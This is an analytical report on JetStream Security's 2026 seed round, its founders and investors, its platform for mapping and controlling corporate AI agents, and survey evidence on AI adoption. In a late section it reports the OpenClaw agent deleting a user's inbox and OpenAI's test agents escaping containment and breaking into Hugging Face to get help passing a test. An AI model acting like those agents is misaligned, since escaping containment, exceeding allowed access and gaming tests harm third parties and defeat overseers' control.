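# JetStream Security's $34 million seed round and its platform for governing AI agents in companies

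## The March 2026 funding round and the company behind it

On 3 March 2026 JetStream Security, a Californian start-up, announced that it had raised $34 million in a seed round, usually a young company's first substantial sale of shares to investors. JetStream sells software that lets businesses watch and control their AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as reading files, calling other software or sending messages. The venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures led the round. The CrowdStrike Falcon Fund, run by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, also took part, as did three angel investors, who put in their own money: George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike; Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the cloud security company Wiz; and Frederic Kerrest, vice chairman of Okta, which sells software for managing logins.

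Until that day the company had worked out of public view, or "in stealth". *How JetStream Aims To Build A ‘Lasting’ AI Security Platform* (Alspach, 2026) dates its founding to 2025. It had applied to register its name by 2 December of that year, according to *JETSTREAM SECURITY Trademark*, TrademarkDir's copy of the US trademark record. *CrowdStrike and SentinelOne veterans raise $34M to tackle enterprise AI’s governance gap* (Nolan, 2026) puts its staff at around 40 when it emerged from stealth.

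### The terms of the round

Most public information about the terms comes from the company. In its launch announcement, *Cybersecurity Heavyweights Launch JetStream with $34M Seed Round to Bring Governance* (2026), JetStream Security called the round "massively over-subscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than it chose to take, and said the round closed in a matter of weeks. It did not say how much more they offered or when the round closed. Redpoint Ventures lists JetStream on its website as a 2026 seed investment under partners Erica Brescia and Jordan Segall. If that year refers to the deal rather than the publicity, the round closed in the first nine weeks of 2026.

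The larger gap is the valuation, or the price the round put on the whole company, which neither JetStream nor Redpoint gave in these accounts. Without it, an outsider can't tell how much of the company the founders sold. For illustration, $34 million would buy a fifth of a company worth $170 million after the investment, or a tenth of one worth $340 million. JetStream also did not break the total down by investor, so the list of names is poor evidence of how much anyone invested. Kurtz, Rappaport, Kerrest and the Falcon Fund may each have put in a large sum or a token one.

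JetStream said it would spend the money on its engineering, product, sales and marketing teams. Arghire reported the same plan in *AI Security Firm JetStream Launches With $34 Million in Seed Funding*. The plan covers nearly everything a young software company spends money on, and JetStream gave no amounts. The company was more specific about why it raised the money. In *Cleared for Takeoff* (2026), a blog post on the round, it argued that businesses have built agents they are afraid to use because they cannot see or vouch for what the agents do.

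Accounts of the launch disagree about who led the round. TBPN Digest's *JetStream Security emerges from stealth with $34M seed to build AI governance* (2026), a short summary of an interview with the chief executive, mistakenly names Redpoint and CrowdStrike's Falcon Fund as joint leaders. JetStream, Nolan and Arghire all name Redpoint alone, and CrowdStrike states on its page about the fund, *Fostering an Ecosystem of Security and IT Leaders*, that the fund "will not lead rounds" and invests beside a lead investor. The difference has some importance because a lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms that the others then accept. CrowdStrike runs the fund in partnership with the venture firm Accel. Besides money, it offers the companies it backs a place in its marketplace and help with integration, marketing and sales. Its criteria for choosing companies include use of CrowdStrike's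 own Falcon software.

Sources also disagree about where JetStream is based. The launch announcement carried a San Francisco dateline, Nolan called the company San Francisco-based, and JetStream Security (2026) still used that dateline in a press release of 27 May. But the company's standard customer contract, the *JetStream Master Subscription Agreement* (JetStream Security, 2026), in force from 30 April, describes it as a Delaware corporation with its principal place of business in Santa Clara, about an hour's drive south. Redpoint also lists Santa Clara, and the trademark application of December 2025 has the same street address as the contract. A contract and a trademark filing are stronger evidence than a dateline, so JetStream is based in Santa Clara and was already based there before the launch.

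### The founders

Seed investors tend to judge a company by its people because it has little revenue to go by. In the launch announcement, Brescia said that both JetStream's team and its product had stood out to Redpoint. Three of the company's four founders worked at SentinelOne, which sells security software and competes with CrowdStrike.

Raj Rajamani, the chief executive, has made his career as a product executive in security. JetStream Security's *About JetStream* (2026) lists him as chief product officer of SentinelOne from 2017 to 2022 and of CrowdStrike from 2023 to 2025, after earlier posts at Cylance, Marketo and McAfee. CrowdStrike's own records support this, but his role there was narrower at first. When he joined in January 2023, he was chief product officer for data, identity, cloud and endpoint products (an endpoint is a laptop, server or other device on a network) and reported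 to a more senior product executive (CrowdStrike, 2023). He became head of all products that July, according to CrowdStrike's staff biography, *Raj Rajamani*.

Jared Phipps, the chief operating officer, ran sales and solution engineering at SentinelOne from 2018 to 2024 and was chief revenue officer at two smaller security companies, Dazz and Reach Security. Earlier in his career, he worked at Fidelis Cybersecurity and MITRE and served in the US Air Force.

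Venu Vissamsetty, the chief architect, has the background closest to the product. After more than a decade at McAfee, he co-founded Attivo Networks, where he spent eight years working on detecting account misuse and on deception, which means planting decoys for intruders to touch. SentinelOne bought Attivo for $616 million, and Vissamsetty stayed on as a vice president of engineering from 2022 to 2024. This experience is fairly directly relevant to JetStream because much of what it sells depends on knowing which account did what.

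Jatheen "AJ" Anand, the chief technology officer, is the only founder who did not work at SentinelOne. He held senior engineering posts at Symantec, Veritas and Cohesity, where he built large storage and data protection systems, then worked at Lightning AI from 2022 to 2023 and at Khoros from 2023 to 2025. He has experience running AI infrastructure, which the other three founders' biographies do not mention.

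CrowdStrike's ties to JetStream go beyond its investment. The 2023 announcement that Rajamani, now JetStream's chief executive, was joining CrowdStrike also introduced Daniel Bernard, another recruit from SentinelOne, as chief business officer. In it, Kurtz credited both men with driving the strategy that helped SentinelOne go public. Bernard still holds that post at CrowdStrike and now sits on JetStream's advisory board, as does CrowdStrike's chief architect, Ram Venugopalan. In June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) named JetStream as one of eight partners whose products connect to its own AI security software. None of this is improper, but praise from CrowdStrike is weak evidence about the product because it comes from people with a stake in JetStream or a long history with its founders.

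### AI agents and how they reach a company's data

JetStream set out to control AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If a customer writes to a telephone company for a copy of last month's bill, a chatbot could explain where to find it. An agent could look up the customer's record, attach the bill to an email and send it. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last, rather than following an order set by a programmer. If the record contains two addresses, for example, it may check a second database. This flexibility makes agents useful but hard to supervise, because nobody can list in advance all the systems and data an agent will use.

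A model by itself produces only text, so to reach the customer database it needs a program that turns its requests into actions. One common kind is the MCP server, which offers tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for such connections. The server gives the agent a list of tools with a description of each. The model then produces a request, known as a "tool call", that names one of the tools and fills in the details, here the customer's number. The server runs the request against the database and returns the answer, which the model uses to select its next step.

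One server may offer several tools, some more dangerous than others. The server in front of the customer database might have one tool for reading a record and another for deleting it. JetStream Security's September 2026 press release, *JetStream Announces Clearance, a Reasoning Engine That Authorizes Every AI Agent Action*, uses this example to show that a team can switch on a server's read tool and block its delete tool. Allowing an agent to connect to a server therefore settles only part of what it may do there. A common standard also makes it easy for employees to add connections that nobody has reviewed. Phipps told Nolan that developers routinely download AI plug-ins from the internet without their IT department's knowledge, and that these often introduce security flaws.

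The database also has to identify the source of each request. A human clerk would log in with a name and a password. An agent uses an account or a secret key that the company has issued to a piece of software, which security people call a non-human identity. Such accounts are much older than AI agents. A program that makes nightly backups needs one too, but it does the same thing every night, while an agent's actions vary. If five agents share one key, the database's log will show that the key deleted a record, but not which agent used it or on whose behalf. JetStream Security's *AI Is Ready. Trust Isn’t* describes the company's approach, which is to tie every identity and every key to a responsible owner so that someone can trace each tool call back to a person.

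JetStream uses inconsistent terms for identities. On its website and in its launch announcement, it lists three kinds, "human, agentic, and non-human", which treats an agent's account as separate from a non-human one. In its listing on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, it divides all activity into human and non-human. The two-way split is simpler, and under it an agent's account counts as non-human.

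### What sellers mean by AI governance

In public policy, "AI governance" covers laws, treaties and safety standards. Companies that sell AI governance software use the term more narrowly, to mean knowing which AI systems a business runs, who is responsible for them and what they are allowed to do, and enforcing those limits. JetStream divides this work into five capabilities: finding the AI already in use, including tools employees use without approval ("shadow AI"); describing how each system is put together; tying identities to owners; comparing live behaviour with the approved design; and tracking costs.

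Others give AI governance roughly the same scope. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, says on its *Prisma AIRS* product page that it can discover AI apps and agents, assess their risk, protect their interactions and govern the agents. InfoQ's *Governing AI in the Cloud*, a guide for software architects, starts with discovering shadow AI, then covers classifying data, enforcing access rights and writing policies as code that a computer can apply. Both include discovery and control, as JetStream does. JetStream also emphasizes cost, and Phipps told Alspach that the company added spending controls because partners and customers asked for them.

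JetStream's five capabilities all work on the model's connections, keys, permissions and budget, and do not change how it reasons or what it is inclined to do. Governance in this sense means accepting that the model is unreliable and trying to limit the damage, much as a bank limits spending on a company card. It also supports governance in the wider, legal sense, because records of who did what can help a business show that it follows the rules. JetStream advertises its product as support for compliance with the EU's AI Act, among other frameworks.

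Nolan's report opens with a case of what can happen without such limits. OpenClaw, an AI agent meant to manage its user's calendar, check in for flights and answer email, became very popular in February 2026. Within weeks, security researchers found more than 30,000 copies of it exposed on the internet, and an AI safety researcher at Meta watched it delete her inbox before she could stop it. JetStream's founders cite OpenClaw as an example of the problem they want to solve. It illustrates the problem but doesn't show whether their product works, and an assistant that one person runs on her own email is quite different from the systems used by the companies JetStream sells to.

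### What the product is said to do

According to JetStream Security's white paper *JetStream AI Blueprints* (2026), the company's software keeps a running inventory, called the Manifest, of the agents, models, datasets, MCP servers and identities in a business. From the activity it observes, the software draws a Blueprint for each AI workflow, a map of which agent uses which model, data and tools, and under whose identity. Once someone at the business has approved that pattern, the software compares later activity with it and raises an alert when the activity deviates, for instance when a customer support agent starts to query a financial dataset. The company says the software also permits and stops activity.

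JetStream controls what an agent may do through a checkpoint on the agent's calls and through keys that the business issues to a particular identity and can revoke. Rajamani told Alspach that the software can flag an action, block it, or hold it until a person approves. On 27 July 2026, nearly five months after the round, JetStream released a dedicated way to stop agents, the "AI Kill Switch", which shuts down a single agent and leaves the others running. The company announced it in *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents*.

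## What a seed round of $34 million means

Redpoint and the other investors bought their shares before JetStream had any public record of sales. That is normal for a seed round, but the amount was unusually large, roughly eight to eleven times what a typical American start-up raises at this stage. How much we can infer from it depends on how investors decide on such amounts.

### How a round puts a price on a company

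In a seed round, a company normally creates new shares and sells them to investors, and the money goes to the company rather than its founders. Besides the lead investor and any angels, the buyers may include corporate venture funds, through which established companies buy stakes in start-ups. A corporate fund aims to make a profit, but its parent company may also want an early look at new technology or more products that work with its own. CrowdStrike's Falcon Fund invested in JetStream's round as a corporate venture fund.

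The share price implies a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is that value before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the cash. The post-money valuation also equals the amount raised divided by the fraction of the company sold.

Neither figure is public for JetStream, so these examples are hypothetical. If the investors took 20% of the company, the post-money valuation would be the $170 million already mentioned, and the pre-money valuation, which excludes the new cash, would be $136 million. If they took 25%, the post-money valuation would be $34 million divided by 0.25, or $136 million, and the pre-money valuation would be $102 million. Because $136 million is the pre-money valuation in one example and the post-money valuation in the other, a "valuation" quoted without either label can mislead.

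Of the two examples, 20% is closer to common practice. Carta, whose software many start-ups use to record who owns their shares, publishes statistics on its customers' rounds. *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026) put the median stake sold in seed and Series A rounds at between 19% and 20%. The seed median had fallen to 18% by July, according to *Carta Data LinkedIn* (Walker, 2026). Carta's *Definitive US Startup Fundraising Benchmarks for 2025* notes that even a large seed round usually sells about 20%.

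If investors take about a fifth of a company whatever the size of the round, doubling the round doubles the valuation, even if nothing about the company has changed. Andy Triedman of the venture firm Theory Ventures told Dowd that this has been pushing prices up. A high valuation for JetStream would therefore be partly a result of the $34 million round rather than separate evidence of the company's quality.

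The phrase "massively over-subscribed" also does not show that JetStream needed $34 million. When investors offer more than a company is seeking, the company can turn some away, raise its price or take more money. Sandeep Menon, chief executive of the marketing software company Auxia, told Dowd that Auxia had planned to raise less than the $23.5 million it took in its combined seed and Series A funding, but accepted more because demand was strong. JetStream may have done something similar, but it gave no original target in its launch announcement.

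The announced total of a round may also not show how the money arrives. In their mid-2026 survey of the US market in *Venture Monitor*, Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026) warn that many of the largest rounds come in instalments or include money promised earlier, and that the published valuation is usually the highest price anyone paid. Their warning was about much bigger deals than JetStream's, but JetStream did not say in its announcement whether it received the $34 million all at once.

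### How $34 million compares

*Venture Monitor*, by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade group, gives the median seed round as $3.5 million in 2025 and $3.0 million in the first half of 2026. Walker's median is higher, at $4.1 million for the six months to July 2026, because he counted only software companies on Carta and left out top-up rounds. JetStream's $34 million was about eight times Walker's median and eleven times PitchBook's for 2026. The median seed-stage company in Walker's data was worth $24.3 million in total, less than JetStream raised.

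Comparing JetStream's round with the median makes it look more exceptional than it was, because a minority of seed rounds are now very large. The data company Crunchbase counted about 360 US seed rounds of $10 million or more in 2025, according to its article *Seed Funding Hasn’t Stalled, But It’s Skewing Larger*, reprinted by CryptoRank. They made up 9% of seed rounds above $200,000, up from 2% in 2018, and raised 51% of the money. More than 300 of them were between $10 million and $50 million, as JetStream's was. Some seed rounds are far larger, such as the $480 million that the AI lab Humans& raised, which Fortune (2026) reported in January.

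It was also larger than most rounds at the next stage, the Series A. Walker's median was $14.4 million for a Series A and $25 million for a Series B, the round after that, both less than JetStream raised in its first round. In principle, a seed round pays for building a product and finding the first customers, and a Series A pays for selling more of a product that some customers already buy. Investors often judge whether a company is ready for a Series A by its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions. The old rule of thumb was about $1 million, but the investment firm DataTribe now puts a strong Series A closer to $3 million, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*.

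The "seed" label indicates that JetStream's round was an early one, but it gives little idea of how much the company has to spend. Geordie AI, a London company that also sells security and governance for AI agents, raised less at a nominally later stage, announcing a $30 million Series A in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*). The NVCA (2026) calls round labels "increasingly meaningless", citing 14 seed or pre-seed deals above $100 million in 2025.

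Three other security companies announced rounds in 2026 that press reports also called seeds. Ent Security raised $100 million (Dina, 2026, *Ent Security raises $100M to bring prevention back to cyber*), the Spanish company NeuralTrust raised $20 million (Dina, 2026, *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents*), and Dante Security raised $10 million (Orbach, 2026, *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents*).

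| Company | Seed round | Lead investor | Announced in 2026 | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ent Security | $100 million | Decibel | June | Small AI models that run on a device to prevent attacks |
| JetStream Security | $34 million | Redpoint Ventures | March | Mapping and control of a company's AI agents |
| NeuralTrust | $20 million | Alstin Capital | June | A single control layer over a company's AI agents |
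| Dante Security | $10 million | NFX | November | Monitoring of AI agents, with links to the employees responsible |

Ent is a poor match because it mainly protects devices. Dante is the closest match because it also ties an agent's actions to a responsible person, and it raised less than a third as much as JetStream. JetStream also raised more than NeuralTrust and Dante combined. Geography may explain some of that gap. NeuralTrust, based in Barcelona, calls its $20 million the largest cybersecurity seed round by any company in the European Union. Dina advises some caution about that claim but does not find it outlandish.

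### How long the money lasts

Most of a young software company's spending goes on people. Suppose each employee costs JetStream $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits, equipment and a share of office and computing bills. With the roughly 40 people it had at launch, it would spend about $12 million a year, and the $34 million would last about 2.8 years. With 80 people, it would last about 1.4 years.

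JetStream said it would hire, so it is unlikely to stay at 40 employees. If it grew steadily from 40 to 80 over its first year, it would spend about $18 million, and the remaining $16 million would last another eight months. On those assumptions, the money would run out around the end of 2027. Revenue would make it last longer, though not by much at first. Annual revenue of $3 million, DataTribe's benchmark for a strong Series A, would pay for ten employees.

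The $300,000 is a guess, and the true figure could be higher. Roseanne Wincek, co-founder of the venture firm Renegade Partners, says in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026) that competition has made staff in San Francisco very expensive and that computing costs have soared. So the round gives JetStream perhaps two years to build a business, and less if it hires quickly. That gives a customer some assurance that the supplier will still exist next year, but less assurance for a three-year contract.

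### Why investors paid before there were sales

Wincek told Chittum that most founders now probably need $1 million in annual recurring revenue to raise a decent seed round, an amount that used to be enough for a Series A. But "ultra-pedigree" founders, Wincek said, can raise very large rounds "with a deck and nothing else". JetStream had more than a slide deck. It launched a product on the day it announced the round and said it was already working with Fortune 500 companies. It named none of them in that announcement and gave no revenue figure, so the investors probably relied heavily on the founders' careers.

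JetStream Security's *Cybersecurity Heavyweights Launch JetStream with $34M Seed Round* (2026) quotes Redpoint partner Erica Brescia on the deal. She argued that AI is advancing faster than most businesses can safely absorb, and that JetStream's product addresses that problem. She also said the founders had been "ahead of every major security shift" and that Redpoint trusted them to stay ahead.

Brescia is well placed to judge a company like this. She co-founded the software company Bitnami, which VMware bought in 2019, and was chief operating officer of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, before joining Redpoint in 2022, according to Redpoint's *Erica Brescia*. But the founders' records at Attivo, SentinelOne and CrowdStrike are a better argument for JetStream than the slogan "every major security shift". Those records make it more likely that JetStream can build and sell security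 software, though the founders gained most of that experience in markets where customers already knew they needed a product.

Expected customer demand is harder to assess. JetStream attributed the speed of the round to strong demand from both investors and enterprises, but the speed is evidence only of investor demand. The investors may all have been making the same guess about what businesses will buy.

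Many investors were making that guess in 2026. AI security accounted for more than one in three cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter, Zorz reports from DataTribe's figures, and most of those companies were working on securing AI agents. A crowded field can raise the price of the few companies that investors think are ahead, even though competition makes any one company less likely to win. Lindsey Mignano, a lawyer who advises early-stage investors, told Dowd that firms which once wrote three seed cheques of $3 million now write one of $9 million. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records*, drawing on PitchBook and NVCA, gives a reason: AI develops so quickly that a company with more cash can move faster than its rivals.

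The size of the investors matters too. Wincek said that for firms that invest at several stages, the difference between a $10 million cheque and a $50 million one is almost trivial. Redpoint invests from seed to growth stage. For such a firm, part of the appeal of a seed deal may be the chance to invest more later if the company does well.

None of these reasons fully explains the amount. Ent's founders built RiskIQ and Microsoft's Security Copilot, and Dante's chief founder ran the Israeli operations of the security company Imperva. Both teams had strong records, as JetStream's did, yet the three companies' rounds ranged from $10 million to $100 million.

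### The risk in a large seed

Carta's *Seed deals level out while Series A continues downward spiral* describes the traditional view among venture investors that most seed investments fail and a fund needs only one or two to succeed. Those successes therefore have to be very large, and the higher the starting price, the larger they have to be.

SentinelOne's $616 million purchase of Attivo, part of JetStream's own history, gives a rough idea of what the investors could earn. If they own 20% and JetStream sells for the same amount, they receive about $123 million, or 3.6 times their money. But JetStream will probably sell more shares first. At Walker's median rates for a Series A and a Series B, the 20% would shrink to about 14%, and the same sale would return 2.6 times. That is a decent profit on one deal but not enough to make up for many failures. A sale at $1 billion, the reported value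 of Cyera's July 2026 deal for Oasis Security, another AI agent security company, would return about 4.2 times. Given the seed round's price, Redpoint presumably hopes for a much bigger exit than Attivo's, which is consistent with the founders telling Alspach that they are not looking for a quick one.

A high price also makes the next round harder. If JetStream was worth $170 million after the seed round, it has to persuade new investors that it is now worth more, or accept a "down round", a sale of shares at a lower price than before. Walker's median company was worth $80 million after a Series A and $191 million after a Series B, so JetStream would need to look almost like a typical Series B company just to hold its value. Stanford and colleagues write that companies which raised at elevated prices must show fast growth or risk a down round, and that the time between rounds has been shrinking.

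There is little evidence on how companies with very large seed rounds have fared, partly because such rounds were rare until recently and many of the companies have not had time to succeed or fail. The nearest precedent is the boom of 2021. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that companies that last raised money that year now trade at a 59.1% discount when existing holders sell their shares privately. That figure is not specific to seed rounds, and companies that have gone five years without raising money are likely to be the weaker ones, so it probably overstates the danger.

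Some evidence points the other way. PitchBook tracks deals by a group of leading investors, and its *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* puts their median seed round in 2025 at 3.3 times the overall median. The *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* refers to a historic gap in exits and valuation growth between start-ups backed by these investors and the rest, and suggests that the extra capital could widen it. But this compares start-ups by investor, not by round size. Leading investors may simply choose better companies, in which case the extra money would explain little of the gap.

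The valuation that only 5% of seed companies exceed rose from $72.2 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $200.4 million a year later. Walker expects that most companies at that level will not turn out to be worth the increase. In both illustrations above, JetStream's valuation falls between those two figures, so it would have been in the top 5% in spring 2025 but was below that threshold, though still very high, by spring 2026. Walker also notes that start-ups in the top tenth at seed do not always stay there at Series A.

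### What the backers' names tell a buyer

JetStream uses its investors as a credential. Its website introduces them under the heading "Backed by Operators Who’ve Built the Future" and says they are betting on JetStream. A security manager deciding whether to buy the software might reasonably ask how much weight to give their backing.

George Kurtz's decision to put his own money into Rajamani's next company is evidence of Rajamani's ability. As CrowdStrike's chief executive, Kurtz had a much better view of Rajamani's work as head of products there than an outside investor could get from interviews, and he would probably have known if Rajamani was poor at the job. But if the cheque was small, it may reflect goodwill towards a former colleague as much as conviction.

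The Falcon Fund's investment, Kurtz's own investment and Rajamani's old job all come from ties to CrowdStrike, so they are not separate endorsements. The fund also does not lead rounds, so its investment is not an independent check on the price. The investments by Redpoint, Rappaport and Kerrest count for more because they came from outside CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike has business reasons to support start-ups whether or not each one is the best in its field. *AI-powered DLP gets a second act with Jazz and CrowdStrike* (Villamil, 2026) reports that Jazz, another young company, won CrowdStrike's start-up accelerator and then put its data protection software on CrowdStrike's Falcon platform. Each such addition gives customers another reason to stay with Falcon. The tie to JetStream may have practical value for a business that already uses Falcon, since the two companies have a reason to keep their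 products working together. A business that uses a rival's software gets much less from the tie.

An executive's personal investment doesn't commit the executive's company to JetStream. In July 2026, Okta, where Kerrest is vice chairman, said it would buy Permiso, a deal that would give Okta its own AI agent security. CrowdStrike also sells software that competes with part of JetStream's platform.

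A fund can sensibly back a company that will probably fail, as long as success would pay enough. But a business that lets JetStream's software decide which of its AI agents may act needs the software to work on its own systems. A buyer can't tell from the investors' names how many agents the software misses, how often it raises false alarms, or whether it blocks the right actions. The buyer could learn more from a trial on its own network, or from a customer with no stake in JetStream.

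## Whether lack of trust holds back AI in companies

JetStream raised its money on an argument about what businesses need. In its launch announcement, JetStream Security called lack of trust "the main blocker to wider adoption" of AI and the reason so many companies struggle to get from pilot to production. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Companies do not know what AI they are running.
2. That ignorance causes harm.
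3. Fear of the harm keeps AI out of production, meaning everyday business use.
4. Being able to see and control AI removes the fear.
5. So companies will pay for software that lets them see and control it.

The claim that fear holds back AI in companies matters most to JetStream's sales pitch. If it is true, JetStream sells a way to get more out of AI. Otherwise it sells protection, a more ordinary product that may still be worth buying.

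### What "trust" covers

"AI adoption is not a technology challenge, it's a trust challenge," Rajamani told Nolan. Whether that is right depends on why a manager distrusts AI. She may doubt that the agent that emails customers copies of their telephone bills works, because it might attach the wrong bill, or that it is secure, because a stranger might trick it into sending someone else's. Or she may worry that after a mistake nobody could find out which agent made it and who should answer for it.

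JetStream's software deals mainly with accountability and partly with security, and it does not make the model better at choosing the right bill. So a survey in which managers doubt the quality of AI's work is weak evidence of demand for JetStream, even if they call their doubt a lack of trust.

Even on accountability, people may want explanations of an AI's conclusions, which JetStream does not offer. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) reports on security staff in finance who use AI to study threats. Half rated trust in AI as a major challenge, and one officer said auditors would reject any conclusion the team could not explain. A record of which data and tools an agent used would answer some of an auditor's questions, but it would not show why the model drew its conclusion from the data.

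### Whether companies know what AI they run

In a report on the launch, Nolan mentions research suggesting that around 70% of organizations believe they have shadow AI. The closest match is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that the research firm Gartner conducted between March and May 2025. Gartner (2025) reported that 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public generative AI tools.

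That figure includes cases that were only suspected, and it covers employees using forbidden chatbots, not agents that a company has built and lost track of. Phipps told Nolan that he regularly sees employees paste sensitive company data into personal ChatGPT or Claude accounts, and that customers usually have more shadow AI than they think. He sells a remedy for this, but independent evidence also points to unofficial use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without the firm formally adopting it.

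Employees may not know that they are breaking a rule. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes a software organization where 41 of 65 staff were not aware of any AI policy and another 18 were unclear on the details. These figures come from a single workplace and measure what staff knew, not whether a policy existed.

There is less evidence about agents than about chatbots. Only 21% of the companies surveyed for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. One AI leader, interviewed separately for the report, described discovering that the company had no clear inventory of its active AI tools and models. A company can lack mature governance and still know which agents it runs, so the 21% figure doesn't show how many companies don't know. The claim that companies don't know what AI they are running is plausible for agents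 but well supported only for chatbots.

### Whether the ignorance causes harm

The most widely quoted figures on harm come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches, conducted by the Ponemon Institute. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, shadow AI played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier, and over two-thirds of the organizations had no processes to limit it. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) estimated that a high level of shadow AI added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach.

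These numbers are less alarming than they look. Every organization in the study had been breached, so it cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. As more employees use AI, it will be present in more incidents, including ones it did not cause. Companies with a lot of shadow AI may also be careless in other ways that make a breach more expensive. IBM, which sponsors and analyses the study, also sells security software.

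More than 20% of the organizations reported a breach aimed at an AI model or application, according to IBM (2026). The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces, and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each. An inventory of AI tools could help with the plug-ins, because a company cannot check a plug-in it does not know about. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 92% of the organizations whose models were attacked had failed to control access to them properly, which can happen even with systems a company knows well.

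### OpenClaw and the intrusion at Hugging Face

JetStream's executives have cited two incidents in 2026 as examples of the danger. The first was the exposure of more than 30,000 copies of the personal assistant OpenClaw, which fits JetStream's argument fairly well. An employee who installed OpenClaw on a work laptop could have given it company email and files without the IT department knowing, and software that detected it would have given the company a chance to remove it. But Nolan doesn't say how many of the exposed copies were on company machines.

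The Meta researcher whose inbox OpenClaw deleted knew that the agent was running, so a map of agents would have helped her little. She needed a rule against deleting mail, or a quick way to cut the agent off. OpenClaw's popularity is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fear holds AI back, since thousands of people gave it access to their affairs before anyone had shown it was safe.

The second incident was more serious. On 16 July Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own AI agents were responsible, according to SANS (2026), a security training organization. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would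 help them pass the test.

In a press release on 27 July, Rajamani said the incident "underscores that trust is the industry's central challenge" and called for careful design, thorough testing, constant monitoring and enforced policies (JetStream, 2026). The advice is sensible, but a map of Hugging Face's own agents would not have included the intruders, which belonged to another company. Hugging Face needed ordinary defences against hacking. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf expects such attacks to become among the most common, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). If Wolf is right, much of the danger from agents will come from outside a company, and a map of the company's own agents will be little help against it.

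OpenAI might have gained more from such software, though not from an inventory, because it already knew which agents it was testing. Live monitoring might have raised an alarm when the agents started looking for a way out, and OpenAI said it needed better monitoring of its internal tests. A checkpoint might have helped less, because it can inspect only the traffic that passes through it, and these agents found a way around the barriers meant to contain them. Few of JetStream's customers, however, are likely to test hacking agents with the safeguards off.

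After the intrusion, a security expert quoted by SANS asked who is legally responsible when a company's AI harms another organization, and noted that courts and regulators have not yet answered. Good records could show whose agent did the damage, but they would not settle who is liable for it.

### Where the company's adoption figures come from

JetStream Security argued in its blog post on the round that fear keeps AI out of production. It said that more than 80% of chief executives are optimistic about returns on AI, but only 25% of organizations have moved most of their AI experiments into production. It blamed the gap on a "trust deficit" and gave no source for either figure.

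The 80% matches a survey of 640 chief executives that the consulting firm BCG (2026) published in January. BCG asked whether they were more or less optimistic about AI's ability to deliver value than 12 months before, and 82% were more optimistic. That figure would include an executive who had become less pessimistic but still had doubts. JetStream was more accurate in its launch announcement, where it called the executives "increasingly optimistic". It also said there that half of them think their jobs are at risk if AI fails to pay off, which resembles another finding from the survey.

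The 25% matches Deloitte's survey of 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Deloitte asked them to estimate what share of their AI experiments had gone into production, and a quarter said 40% or more. JetStream misreported this as "the majority", which weakens its own case, because the share of companies that had moved a majority must be 25% or lower. JetStream also left out that 54% expected to reach the 40% mark within three to six months. That result hurts its case more, because companies paralysed by fear would hardly expect such quick progress.

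A low rate is also not necessarily a problem. A company that tries ten ideas and keeps the best three has moved only 30% of its experiments into production, but it may have chosen well.

The rest of Deloitte's report gives JetStream mixed support. Asked which AI risks concerned them most, 73% of respondents chose data privacy or security and 46% chose governance and oversight. Deloitte also lists security reviews and compliance checks among the work that a live system requires but a pilot can skip. But worries about risk don't necessarily stop companies from using AI. Deloitte found that 78% of leaders had grown more confident in the technology and 84% of organizations were spending more on it, and respondents named a shortage of skills as the biggest barrier to building AI into existing work.

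JetStream's *AI Blueprints* (2026), the white paper on its mapping product, cites the bank UBS for the last figure, that only 17% of enterprises run AI at scale. UBS had surveyed IT executives at 130 organizations, and the 17% was up from 14% in March 2025 and 6% in November 2023, according to Palumbo's *AI-Development Spending Is Huge. Why Few Organizations Are Using It* (December 2025).

JetStream gives four main reasons for the low figure: unclear returns, security compliance, data quality and integration with other systems. It calls each "solvable with modern AI governance" and concludes that governance is what blocks AI. UBS's name appears below the whole passage, so a reader could take this conclusion for the bank's. Palumbo reports a different conclusion. Unclear returns were the most common reason, given in 59% of responses, and the UBS analyst Karl Keirstead suggested that businesses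 had not yet found a "killer use case".

This list is hard to reconcile with JetStream's claim that the gap "isn't a technology problem", because data quality and integration are technology problems. Better governance may help a little with both, such as by showing which agent reads which database, but it won't correct the records. Concern about unclear returns is partly doubt about whether AI works well enough to be worth the money. JetStream can show what an agent costs, but the company still has to work out what the agent saves or earns. Only security compliance is clearly the kind of problem JetStream was built to solve.

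Rajamani's claim still holds if "trust" includes confidence that AI works and pays for itself. But then much of the trust companies lack can't come from a map of agents.

### What other surveys say blocks AI

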